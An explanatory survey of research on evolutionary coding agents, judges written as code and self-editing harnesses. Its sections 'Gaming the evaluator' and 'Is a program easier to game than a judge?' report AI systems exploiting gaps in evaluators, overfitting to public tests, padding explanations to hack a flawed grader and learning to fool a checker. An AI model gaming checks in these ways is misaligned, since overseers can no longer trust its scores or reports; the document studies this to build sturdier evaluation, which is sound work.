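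Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems. About 30% of the lines a typical run added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of math runs and used a standard optimizer to adjust only the numerical constants, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program equalled or beat the run's final result. Much of the later search was therefore an inefficient way to tune constants.

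### What a check establishes

These systems use checks that vary widely in strength. The weakest is passing tests, which shows only that the code is right on the inputs tested. The following function should return the largest number in a non-empty list.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The program returns 3 for [1, 3, 2], 9 for [9] and 7 for [−5, 7], so it passes those three tests. For [−4, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Random tests could easily miss this bug. If each test is a list of ten whole numbers from −100 to 100, about one list in 1,100 is entirely negative, so 100 tests will miss the bug about nine times in ten.

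A numerical score helps a search because it can reward small improvements. How much we can conclude from the score depends on the task. The evaluator can check every triple in a cap set of 512 lists, so the set is certain to be valid no matter how the program found it, although a larger one may exist. AlphaEvolve scored a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers by averaging its results over simulations of past workloads, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the rule will work well on future ones.

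The strongest check is a proof against a formal specification, which states in a precise language what must hold for every input. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step of the proof. Georgiev and colleagues did this for one construction that AlphaEvolve found in a three-dimensional geometry problem. An AI system called Deep Think wrote the proof, and another, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

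A correct proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. Suppose the specification for the function above requires only that no number in the list exceed the result. The faulty function satisfies this for every list, so Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the result be in the list.

### Gaming the evaluator

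Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its evaluators. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator that checks only certain points will accept a function that dips below zero between them. They don't report how often this happened.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured a related problem, overfitting to public tests, in programming contests where public test scores guide the search but private tests determine the result. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve, another open-source system, gained 1,606 points on the same private tests.

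Agents can cheat in more ways than single functions can. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent able to run code or use the internet has many more unintended ways to complete a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures saw the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no memorized answers. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, and memorized SWE-bench answers couldn't explain that gain.

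The simplest remedy is to keep some tests hidden from the search. Developers can also limit what the search may change. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only ranks computers that Google's scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't assign a job to a computer unable to run it. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for a model's attention mechanism, the evaluator compared outputs on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

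Noise in the scores requires a different fix. Gideoni and colleagues compared evolved programs that call a model several times to solve competition math problems. The searches had scored each candidate with only three passes over the problems, and the winners all did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote. They propose evaluating candidates in stages to reduce the noise with a reasonable amount of computation.

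Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the evaluator during the search. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its evaluators fixed for a while, then tests new ones against them on a separate set of examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. The system then deletes all scores from the old evaluator, because keeping them left the ranking of agents almost unchanged.

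On coding tasks, adding a learned reviewer to the ordinary tests gave a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by the evolved writing agent, compared with 21.8% for a similar agent evolved with a fixed evaluator, though the difference may be partly because the agent learned what such reviewers accept. On math proofs, the best evolved agent scored higher on average than a system built by hand, but fewer of its proofs were fully correct (48.3% against 55.0%).

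### Who writes the specification

People still decide what the search should optimize. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on speeding up calculations with encrypted data, describes a workflow in which a programmer first writes the instructions, the initial program and the evaluator. Preparing this setup for a math problem took Georgiev and colleagues, on average, a few hours at most. But people often revise their first version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

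How a problem is specified can affect the result more than which search is used. On one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 searches improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three searches reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt can also improve results. ShinkaEvolve found the best known way of packing 26 circles in a square in all three runs with an expert's advice, but in only one with minimal advice. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results on one problem just by telling AlphaEvolve what size of solution was possible.

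### Comparison with loops that rewrite prompts

A finished program with no random steps always gives the same output for the same input. Prompt pipelines often don't, as the repeated scores from Kim's judge showed. But repeating the search for a program is much less predictable than running the program it found. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had produced a new best program and ran each ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical replay recovered 76% of the original score.

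The cost ranges of program search and prompt optimization overlap, as the table shows. The figures for TurboEvolve and OpenEvolve come from *TurboEvolve* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and exclude the cost of running the evaluator.

| Search | Result | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, cheap model | Beat the published bound on an easy math problem | A few dollars |
| TurboEvolve | Solutions to five math problems | $1–10 each |
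| OpenEvolve | Solutions to the same five problems | $15–23 each |
| GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini | Prompts for six benchmark tasks | About $14 each |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | About $22,000 |

The larger difference is that, once the search ends, a cap-set program or a scheduling rule runs without any model calls, while a prompt pipeline makes at least one every time someone uses it. Evolved agents also call a model whenever they run.

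Short programs are easier to inspect than the behaviour a prompt produces. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centers takes up seven lines. If a job would use a share *c* of a computer's free processing power and a share *m* of its free memory, the computer's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule avoids using up one resource while the other sits idle. Suppose a job needs half of the free processors on either of two computers. On the first, it also needs half the free memory, so the score is −3. On the second, it needs only a quarter of the free memory, so the score is −3.25 and the scheduler prefers the first. Google estimates that the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity, and chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can understand and debug it. Longer programs can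 be harder to understand. Georgiev and colleagues had trouble interpreting the search programs AlphaEvolve produced, although they could still study the mathematical objects those programs found.

Prompt loops can handle a much wider range of tasks than program searches, which need a score that a computer can calculate, preferably one that rewards partial progress. No such score measures whether a summary is useful. AlphaEvolve can add a model's rating of qualities such as simplicity, but a search that relies on this rating depends on a model's judgment, as prompt loops do.

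### What happens when the model changes

A finished program that doesn't call a model neither improves nor breaks when a better model comes out. To benefit from the new model, the developer has to run the search again. A prompt pipeline's behavior changes as soon as the developer switches models, for better or worse. This comparison is inferred from how the two work, since no experiment has compared them directly through a series of upgrades.

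The GEPA and Dropbox results showed that prompts carry over only partly to other models. An evolved agent that calls a model is like a prompt pipeline in this respect, because its code stays fixed while the model's behaviour changes.

Rerunning a program search with a stronger model often helps, but not always. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model had little effect on FunSearch's results. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a small model. Georgiev and colleagues found that, on an easier problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. It even helped to use a weaker model now and then, perhaps because it added variety. In *TurboEvolve*, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash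 gave both systems tested a slightly better result on one math problem and a worse one on another.

A disappointing rerun does little harm, because the developer can score the old and new programs with the same evaluator and keep the better one. Reverting a prompt pipeline, however, requires the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn. If the judge also changed, the developer has to rescore the old outputs before comparing them with the new ones, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does whenever it replaces an evaluator.

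## Side-by-side tests of judges written as code

To grade qualities that no formula measures, such as usefulness, a model can write its grading logic once, as a program, instead of reading every output. The program can then do all the grading at almost no cost. The OpenAI cookbook combined short Python graders with a judge, but other researchers have tried to replace the judge with such programs.

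### PAJAMA: many weak programs, one verdict

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge for Automated Model Assessment). Its prompt tells GPT-4o to act as a judge and write its evaluation logic as a Python function. The function takes a question and a response and returns a number, which is higher for better responses. GPT-4o turned six criteria into code:

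- Structure: counts of sentences, headings and linking words such as "therefore".
- Relevance: the overlap in vocabulary or meaning between question and response.
- Readability: grammar errors, repeated words and standard reading-level formulas.
- Bias: sentiment analysis and searches for slanted words.
- Factuality and safety: calls to small neural networks trained to detect false or harmful content.

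The last two are code only in a limited sense, because reading the program doesn't reveal how the network decides.

No single program is reliable, so PAJAMA combines 52. Each votes for the response it scores higher, and Snorkel, a tool for combining noisy labels, gives more weight to the more accurate programs. If the programs make mistakes independently, the best weight for a program with accuracy *a* is log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). For example, if one program is right 80% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their weights are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41. The first program therefore outvotes the other two when both disagree with it, and it is right in 64% of those cases.

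Accuracy can be estimated without labels by comparing the programs with each other. Let *c*₁₂ be how often programs 1 and 2 agree minus how often they disagree. With independent mistakes, *c*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1), and three programs are enough to solve for each accuracy:

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃.

In the example, *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ are 0.12 and *c*₂₃ is 0.04, which gives *a*₁ = 0.8. But the same model wrote all the programs, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If many of them reward length, they will agree often and look more accurate than they are.

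On Prometheus, a dataset of paired responses, accuracy rose from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with 52, which was 5.2% better than a simple majority vote. The researchers also trained small reward models on the programs' verdicts. Writing the programs cost about five cents, while the researchers estimate that labels from a model judge would cost $133 to $300 per dataset. The programs' labels produced worse reward models on most tests. With JudgeLM, another dataset, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 72.8% using the programs' labels and 82.9% using a model's labels. The paper highlights a gain on hard chat questions, but with Prometheus accuracy on those questions rose from 38.4% to 40.6%, still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

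### Better programs and fewer of them

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, rebuilt the system:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs, guided by ten rubrics and ten example pairs. The rubrics include completeness, logical coherence and density of evidence.
2. A text comparison removes programs that nearly duplicate earlier ones.
3. Each program abstains when its two scores are too close. Up to 500 labelled pairs set the threshold.
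4. The system discards programs that are right less than half the time on those pairs and keeps the best of the rest, which left 8 to 21 per dataset.
5. Snorkel combines the votes, and uncertain cases can go to a model judge.

The rubrics improved accuracy on some datasets. Without them, only six to eight programs remained, and accuracy fell from 81.1% to 66.6% on JudgeLM but rose by one percentage point on PandaLM.

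The table shows how often each judge picked the response that the dataset's labels prefer. The programs had no help from a model judge here. When all of them abstained, which happened on about 3% of all pairs and 11% of PandaLM pairs, the researchers picked a response at random. The average counts every pair equally.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Programs | OLMo-2 13B | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4.1 |
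|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 97.3 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8 | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2 | 58.8 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference-700K | People and models | 67.8 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Average | | 78.1 | 79.7 | 85.7 | 87.7 |

The programs came close to OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, and judged 47 times as many pairs per second. They trailed GPT-4.1 most on JudgeLM, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, so part of that gap may reflect GPT-4.1's similarity to GPT-4. On MultiPref, which people labeled, the gap was only 3.4 points.

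Stronger models wrote better judges. On JudgeLM, programs written by GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.8%, 80.0% and 81.1% accuracy. But the programs add less when they share the judging with a stronger model. When OLMo-3 7B judged the least certain 42% of pairs, accuracy was 82.2%, slightly above the 81.6% it reached alone. With the stronger Gemma-3 12B, accuracy kept rising as the model judged more pairs, up to 87.4% when it judged all of them.

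Huang and colleagues tested for bias by taking pairs of equally good responses and either swapping their order or adding formatting, fake citations, gendered wording or padding to one of them. The programs changed their verdict in 12.1% of tests on average, less often than any of nine open model judges, but only because order can't affect programs that score each response separately and abstain on ties. (In the 2025 version, a tie counted as a vote for the second response, which probably explains why swapping the order still changed 14% of verdicts.) Across the other four biases, the programs changed their verdict 15.1% of the time, and six of the nine model judges changed theirs less often.

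Programs are easier to repair, though. The 15.1% fell to 9.5% after the coding agent Claude Code edited them, for instance by removing bonuses for bullet points. The researchers had told Claude Code exactly which biases to look for, so this doesn't show that it would find unknown ones.

### One criterion that turns into code and one that doesn't

The first function below checks whether a text has at most 100 words. The second is a simplified attempt to score an argument's cogency, or how well its reasons support its conclusion.

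```python
def short_enough(text):
    return len(text.split()) <= 100

def cogency(text):
    markers = {"because", "since", "therefore", "thus"}
    return sum(w.strip(".,") in markers for w in text.lower().split())
```

The first function is the criterion itself, apart from quibbles about what counts as a word. The second measures something that only tends to accompany cogency. Consider two arguments for starting school later:

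- "Teenagers' body clocks shift during puberty, and tired students learn less."
- "Schools should open later because the sky is blue. Therefore, since grass is green, we must act."

The first argument scores 0 and the second scores 3. A longer list of words wouldn't help, because the program still couldn't check whether a reason supports the conclusion.

In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had three models translate written criteria into Python. GPT-5.5's program rated cogency by counting words such as "because" and "therefore". Across nine versions, the programs picked the better of two arguments 67 to 91% of the time, compared with 90% when GPT-5.5 judged directly. The 91% is the best of nine results on only 94 pairs, so it is probably partly luck. Still, counting such words can work on ordinary writing, because good arguments often contain them. On medical answers, the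 best program was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5.

### ExecJudges: one program per search topic

Some criteria fall between these extremes. Deciding what would answer a question takes understanding, but a model can do that once and then write down what to look for. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to grade search results. Its method, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each search topic. Opus receives the topic, the official grading guidelines, the usual distribution of grades, graded examples from three other topics and five ungraded passages.

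Each program answers four yes-or-no questions about a passage: whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade:

- 0 if the passage is off the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer
- 3 if it has the exact answer and is mainly about the query
- 2 otherwise.

The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for a sentence with a founding verb and the year 1865 or 1878. A passage that gives the 1865 founding gets 3 from all three programs. Another passage, which says only that the name came into use in 1878, gets 1, 0 and 1. The average is 0.67, which rounds down to 0, the same grade the human assessor gave.

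The programs are typically about 70 lines long and mostly search for words and phrases. One, for a topic on whale watching in California, requires an article to mention Californian places at least half as often as places elsewhere. Agreement with the assessors depends on such topic-specific detail, and it almost disappeared when Opus wrote a single program for all topics.

### Agreement with trained assessors

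The researchers tested ExecJudges on seven collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations in which trained assessors at NIST grade the results. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance),

in a version that counts a large difference in grades as worse than a small one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Raw agreement would be misleading, because 96.5% of the tested documents in one collection, Robust04, are irrelevant. A program that called everything irrelevant would be right 96.5% of the time but have an alpha of about zero.

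The table compares ExecJudges with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages per request. In the last two columns, both methods also received 16 human grades for each topic.

| Collection | Programs | Sonnet | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
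| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

Without labels, the programs matched Sonnet on the DL 2019–2021 collections. But Agichtein and colleagues had developed their prompts on DL 2019 and 2020 and changed the method after a trial on DL 2021. On the four collections not used in the design, the programs matched Sonnet on DL 2022 and did worse on the other three. A second Sonnet judge, which graded one passage at a time, did significantly better than the programs on DL 2022 too.

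Human labels helped a lot, and on the first three collections, four labels per topic gave more than half of the gain. However, the researchers used the assessors' grades to choose passages covering every grade, which is possible only after the passages have been graded. Labelling the top three results of a keyword search is more realistic, but it barely changed agreement.

Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and grading with them is then free. This is cheaper than grading with Sonnet once a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents.

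### Where ExecJudges falls short

The programs make their most serious mistakes on passages that answer the query in unexpected words. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explained that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. It used none of those phrases, so it got a 0, although the assessor gave it a 2. On DL 2019 and 2020, the programs gave 0 to more than a quarter of the passages with the top human grade.

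The programs are also poor at separating good systems from slightly better ones. On DL 2022, they put about 94% of all pairs of search systems in the same order as the human grades, but only about 62% of pairs among the ten best. A prompt loop often requires similarly close comparisons, because a rewrite often differs only slightly from the current prompt.

The method also needs a strong model as the writer. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B replaced Opus, alpha on DL 2021 fell from 0.653 to 0.344.

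Revising the programs didn't help. When Opus saw a program's errors on the 16 labelled passages and rewrote it, errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but alpha on other passages changed by no more than 0.006, so the revisions mostly overfit. When Opus revised the guidance in its own prompt, agreement on held-out topics fell slightly. Both tests are small versions of the judge-revision loops described earlier.

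### Is a program easier to game than a judge?

Flattery and hidden instructions in an output have no effect on a program that only counts or matches words. Developers can also search a program for bugs before they use it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this before training starts by fuzzing, which means feeding a grader many odd inputs.

However, a program's rules are explicit and never vary, so an optimizer that finds a loophole can use it every time. If the loop also gives the optimizer the program's reasons for a low score, as many loops do, those reasons may reveal the loophole.

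Nobody has settled whether judges that a model writes as code stay reliable when outputs are optimized against them. In the studies of PAJAMA, ExecRubrics and ExecJudges, the programs graded outputs that no optimizer had shaped to suit them. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger their checks without meeting the criteria, and Agichtein and colleagues say they did not test whether someone could tune a search engine to a published program. The closest evidence comes from training loops that used programs designed by researchers, and the results are mixed.

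In math, programs were harder to fool. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied hand-written rules that compare a model's answer with the answer key in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of their format. They rejected more correct answers as the models being graded got stronger. Adding a small model as a second check raised the trained model's average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. After extra training, a version of that checker was more accurate on fixed examples, but the model being trained learned to fool it. Meaningless symbols or garbled text could fool checkers of this kind.

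Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a small model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, and used an exact calculation to determine which features of the request mattered. One flawed scoring program checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three decided the outcome. If only those three mattered, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score (F1) is 0.55, but the flawed program still gives full marks. During training, the program's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A model judge in the same experiment did no harm, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than judging an essay.

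The two results are consistent if the main problem is a grader giving too much credit for something the optimizer can easily produce. The math rules rarely accepted a wrong answer, while the flawed program rewarded padding. By this standard, the word-counting cogency program would be very easy to game, since an optimizer only has to add "therefore" to the prompt's instructions. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of the damage before training by giving each grader pairs of good and deliberately bad explanations. The flawed program preferred the bad explanation 21% of the time. Developers can run the same test on a judge written as code at almost no cost, if they think of the right bad examples.

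## Experiments that change the model inside the loop

Putting a stronger model into a loop can change the final score, the gain that the loop adds to the starting score, and the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, but these don't have to improve together. Suppose a loop takes a weak model from 40% to 55% and a strong one from 80% to 86%. The strong model finishes 31 points higher, but the loop added only 6 points, compared with 15 for the weak model. However, the loop removed 30% of the strong model's failures and only 25% of the weak model's.

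### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap and measured how it changes with model size. If J(*f*) is the average accuracy of a task model *f*, and *g* is the judge, then

gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f* filtered by *g*) − J(*f*).

To estimate it, they sampled 128 answers to each question, had the judge score each answer once, discarded those with low scores, and compared the remaining answers' accuracy with the full set's. They also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the model's error rate before filtering. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%.

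The researchers tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models on math problems, with each model judging its own answers. With some judging methods, such as having the model reason before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Very small or early models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, mostly had no positive gap, although they could solve some of the problems.

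The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, where the judge only had to label answers as correct or incorrect, the gap was 3.4 points for the 0.5B model, 5.3 for the 1.5B model, 4.7 for the 7B model and 2.4 for the 72B model.

Changing one model at a time helps to explain this. A stronger judge widened the gap when the task model was held fixed, while a stronger task model narrowed it under a fixed judge because its mistakes were harder to spot. When one model plays both roles, upgrading it has both effects at once.

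The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point for Qwen-2 models of every size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On 4 × 4 sudoku, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, Qwen-2 models up to 7B had gaps of about zero, but filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

When Song and colleagues retrained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for every size from 7B to 72B, so larger models didn't keep improving for longer. Retraining also made the answers less varied. In a 7B model, it raised the chance of solving a problem within a few attempts but lowered the chance of solving it within many.

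### Three sizes of model that train on their own verdicts

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared training on a model's own verdicts with training on an answer key, using logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. A Gemma 3 model solved puzzles with two or three people, judged its solutions, and revised them using its own feedback. The researchers then trained it on pairs, each made up of a solution it had rejected and the revision it had accepted. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs labelled with the answer key. The table shows accuracy in percent on test puzzles with two to eight people. The last column is calculated from the others.

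| Model | Before training | Own verdicts and revisions | Answer key | Share of the answer-key gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 0% |
| 4B | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| 12B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |

Larger models had higher final scores, but the 4B model gained the most. Larger models' own verdicts were also better substitutes for the answer key. The 1B model gained nothing, partly because its revisions often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. The 87% is imprecise because the answer key added only 6.1 points. Results for three models on one kind of puzzle also don't establish a general law.

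The 4B model also scored higher when the answer key replaced its own verdicts in the third round of training. It reached 52.6%, compared with 44.1% after three rounds of training on its own verdicts, without revisions. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own verdicts about a broad mix of reasoning problems, it gained only 1.6 points on the math benchmark MATH500.

### Testing the optimizer and the task model separately

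Those loops retrain the model's weights. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, kept the weights fixed and varied the optimizer and the task model independently. The task model works through a batch of tasks, the optimizer reads the attempts and edits the harness, and the task model continues with the edited harness. On two of the three benchmarks, the optimizer could edit only skills, which the task model can load as needed. On the third, MCP-Atlas, the optimizer could also edit the system prompt and add to a memory.

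Each task is scored before the optimizer sees the attempt, so the harness can't contain lessons from the task it is being tested on. The reported score is an average over the whole run, including early tasks, when the harness contained few lessons.

To compare optimizers, the researchers paired each of seven models with the same three task models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified), tool use (MCP-Atlas) and a varied set of tasks (SkillsBench).

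| Optimizer | SWE-bench | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst optimizers never differed by more than 3.1 points, and no model was best on more than one benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench. In one SkillsBench task, which involved counting events in a log, Opus failed without a skill because it left out a filter. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with the same five steps, and Opus solved the task with either skill.

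The results don't show that optimizers are equally good, though. A 3-point difference is small compared with a benchmark score but large compared with these gains. On MCP-Atlas, updates by Opus added six times as much as updates by Qwen3-235B. The experiment was also too small to rank the optimizers reliably. If each SWE-bench score came from an independent sample of tasks, the best and worst of seven equally good optimizers would differ by about 3 points by chance. All seven worked from the same tasks, so the effect of chance is somewhat smaller.

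### Which task models gained most

For the task models, Lin and colleagues report the largest gain from any of three optimizers (Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B), which inflates the result. On SWE-bench, for example, Haiku gained 2.4 points with one optimizer and lost about a point with each of the others. The next table instead shows each model's starting score in percent, followed by its average gain over the three optimizers, calculated from the paper's scores.

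| Task model | SWE-bench | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6, +4.3 | 3.6, +0.2 | 0.0, +4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7, +17.9 | 25.0, +1.6 | 4.7, −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2, +12.7 | 28.0, +4.0 | 0.0, +6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0, +0.3 | 42.4, +0.9 | 5.8, +12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2, +2.7 | 54.0, +2.7 | 24.4, +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2, +2.4 | 61.0, +2.5 | 25.6, +4.6 |

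On SWE-bench, the gains were clearly largest for the mid-strength models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The pattern is weaker on MCP-Atlas, where Opus had the largest gain as a share of its remaining failures. SkillsBench is noisier because it has only 86 tasks, so each task is worth 1.2 points.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained less because they had less room to improve. This is plausible on SWE-bench, where Opus started at 74%, but it can't be the whole explanation on SkillsBench, where Opus initially failed almost three quarters of the tasks and still gained less than Haiku.

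The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had plenty of room to improve but often didn't use the new instructions. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in only 25% of runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one task, the model chose the right skill but put the load request inside a longer command, which the system rejected. Even after loading a skill, Qwen3-32B followed the guidance in only 14% of runs, compared with 76% for Opus. These percentages come from a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

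Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of runs. Weaker models also followed the instructions less closely as a task went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after it loaded a skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

Lin and colleagues recommend spending money on a better task model before a better optimizer, which is sound advice for raising the final score. On MCP-Atlas, Opus started 36 points ahead of Qwen3-235B, while changing the optimizer never moved a task model's score by more than 5.1 points. But Opus was ahead before the loop ran, so that lead isn't evidence that the loop works better with a stronger model.

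### Models that rewrite the code they run on

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) reached a different result by giving both roles to the same model. Each of four models started with a 49-line harness that could run commands but had no time limits and no way to shorten long outputs. In each round, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the records and scores, and edited the harness. It then used the new version for both the tasks and the editing in the next round.

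The loop accepted any edit that kept to a size limit and passed a test run, without checking whether the new harness scored higher than the old one. After five rounds, Xu tested each harness on held-out tasks and compared it with a professionally built one (Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models). The scores are average success rates in percent.

| Model | Starting harness | Professional harness | Self-edited harness | Change from start (95% interval) |
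|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

In each pair from the same company, the stronger model gained more. Sol's figure is the average of three runs that ended within a point of one another, while the other models had one run each. The difference between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash could be chance, so the strongest evidence that weaker models do worse comes from Luna.

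Luna's harness failed because of code that Luna added in the first round to delete old messages when the conversation grew too long. The code sometimes deleted information that Luna still needed, which made runs longer. Luna wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. On tasks with a simulated user, the code also deleted the user's requests, and Luna kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

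Much of the stronger models' gains came from repairing the basic starting harness. Almost all of Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. On five benchmarks that the loop had never used, Sol's harness scored 12.5 points above the starting one, mostly because shortening long outputs raised the score on one search benchmark from 34% to 90%. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain, by contrast, came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer.

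### Why the two experiments disagree

Lin and colleagues found little difference between strong and weak optimizers, yet Luna's edits did serious damage. The problem was Luna's work as an optimizer. Luna had the lowest starting score and gained 8.3 points with Codex, which shows that it had room to improve and can benefit from a good harness.

Limited room to improve may better explain GLM-5.3-Flash's small gain. Claude Code raised its score by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 for GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3-Flash benefits less from a better harness, as it may, its small gain is weak evidence of how good an optimizer it is.

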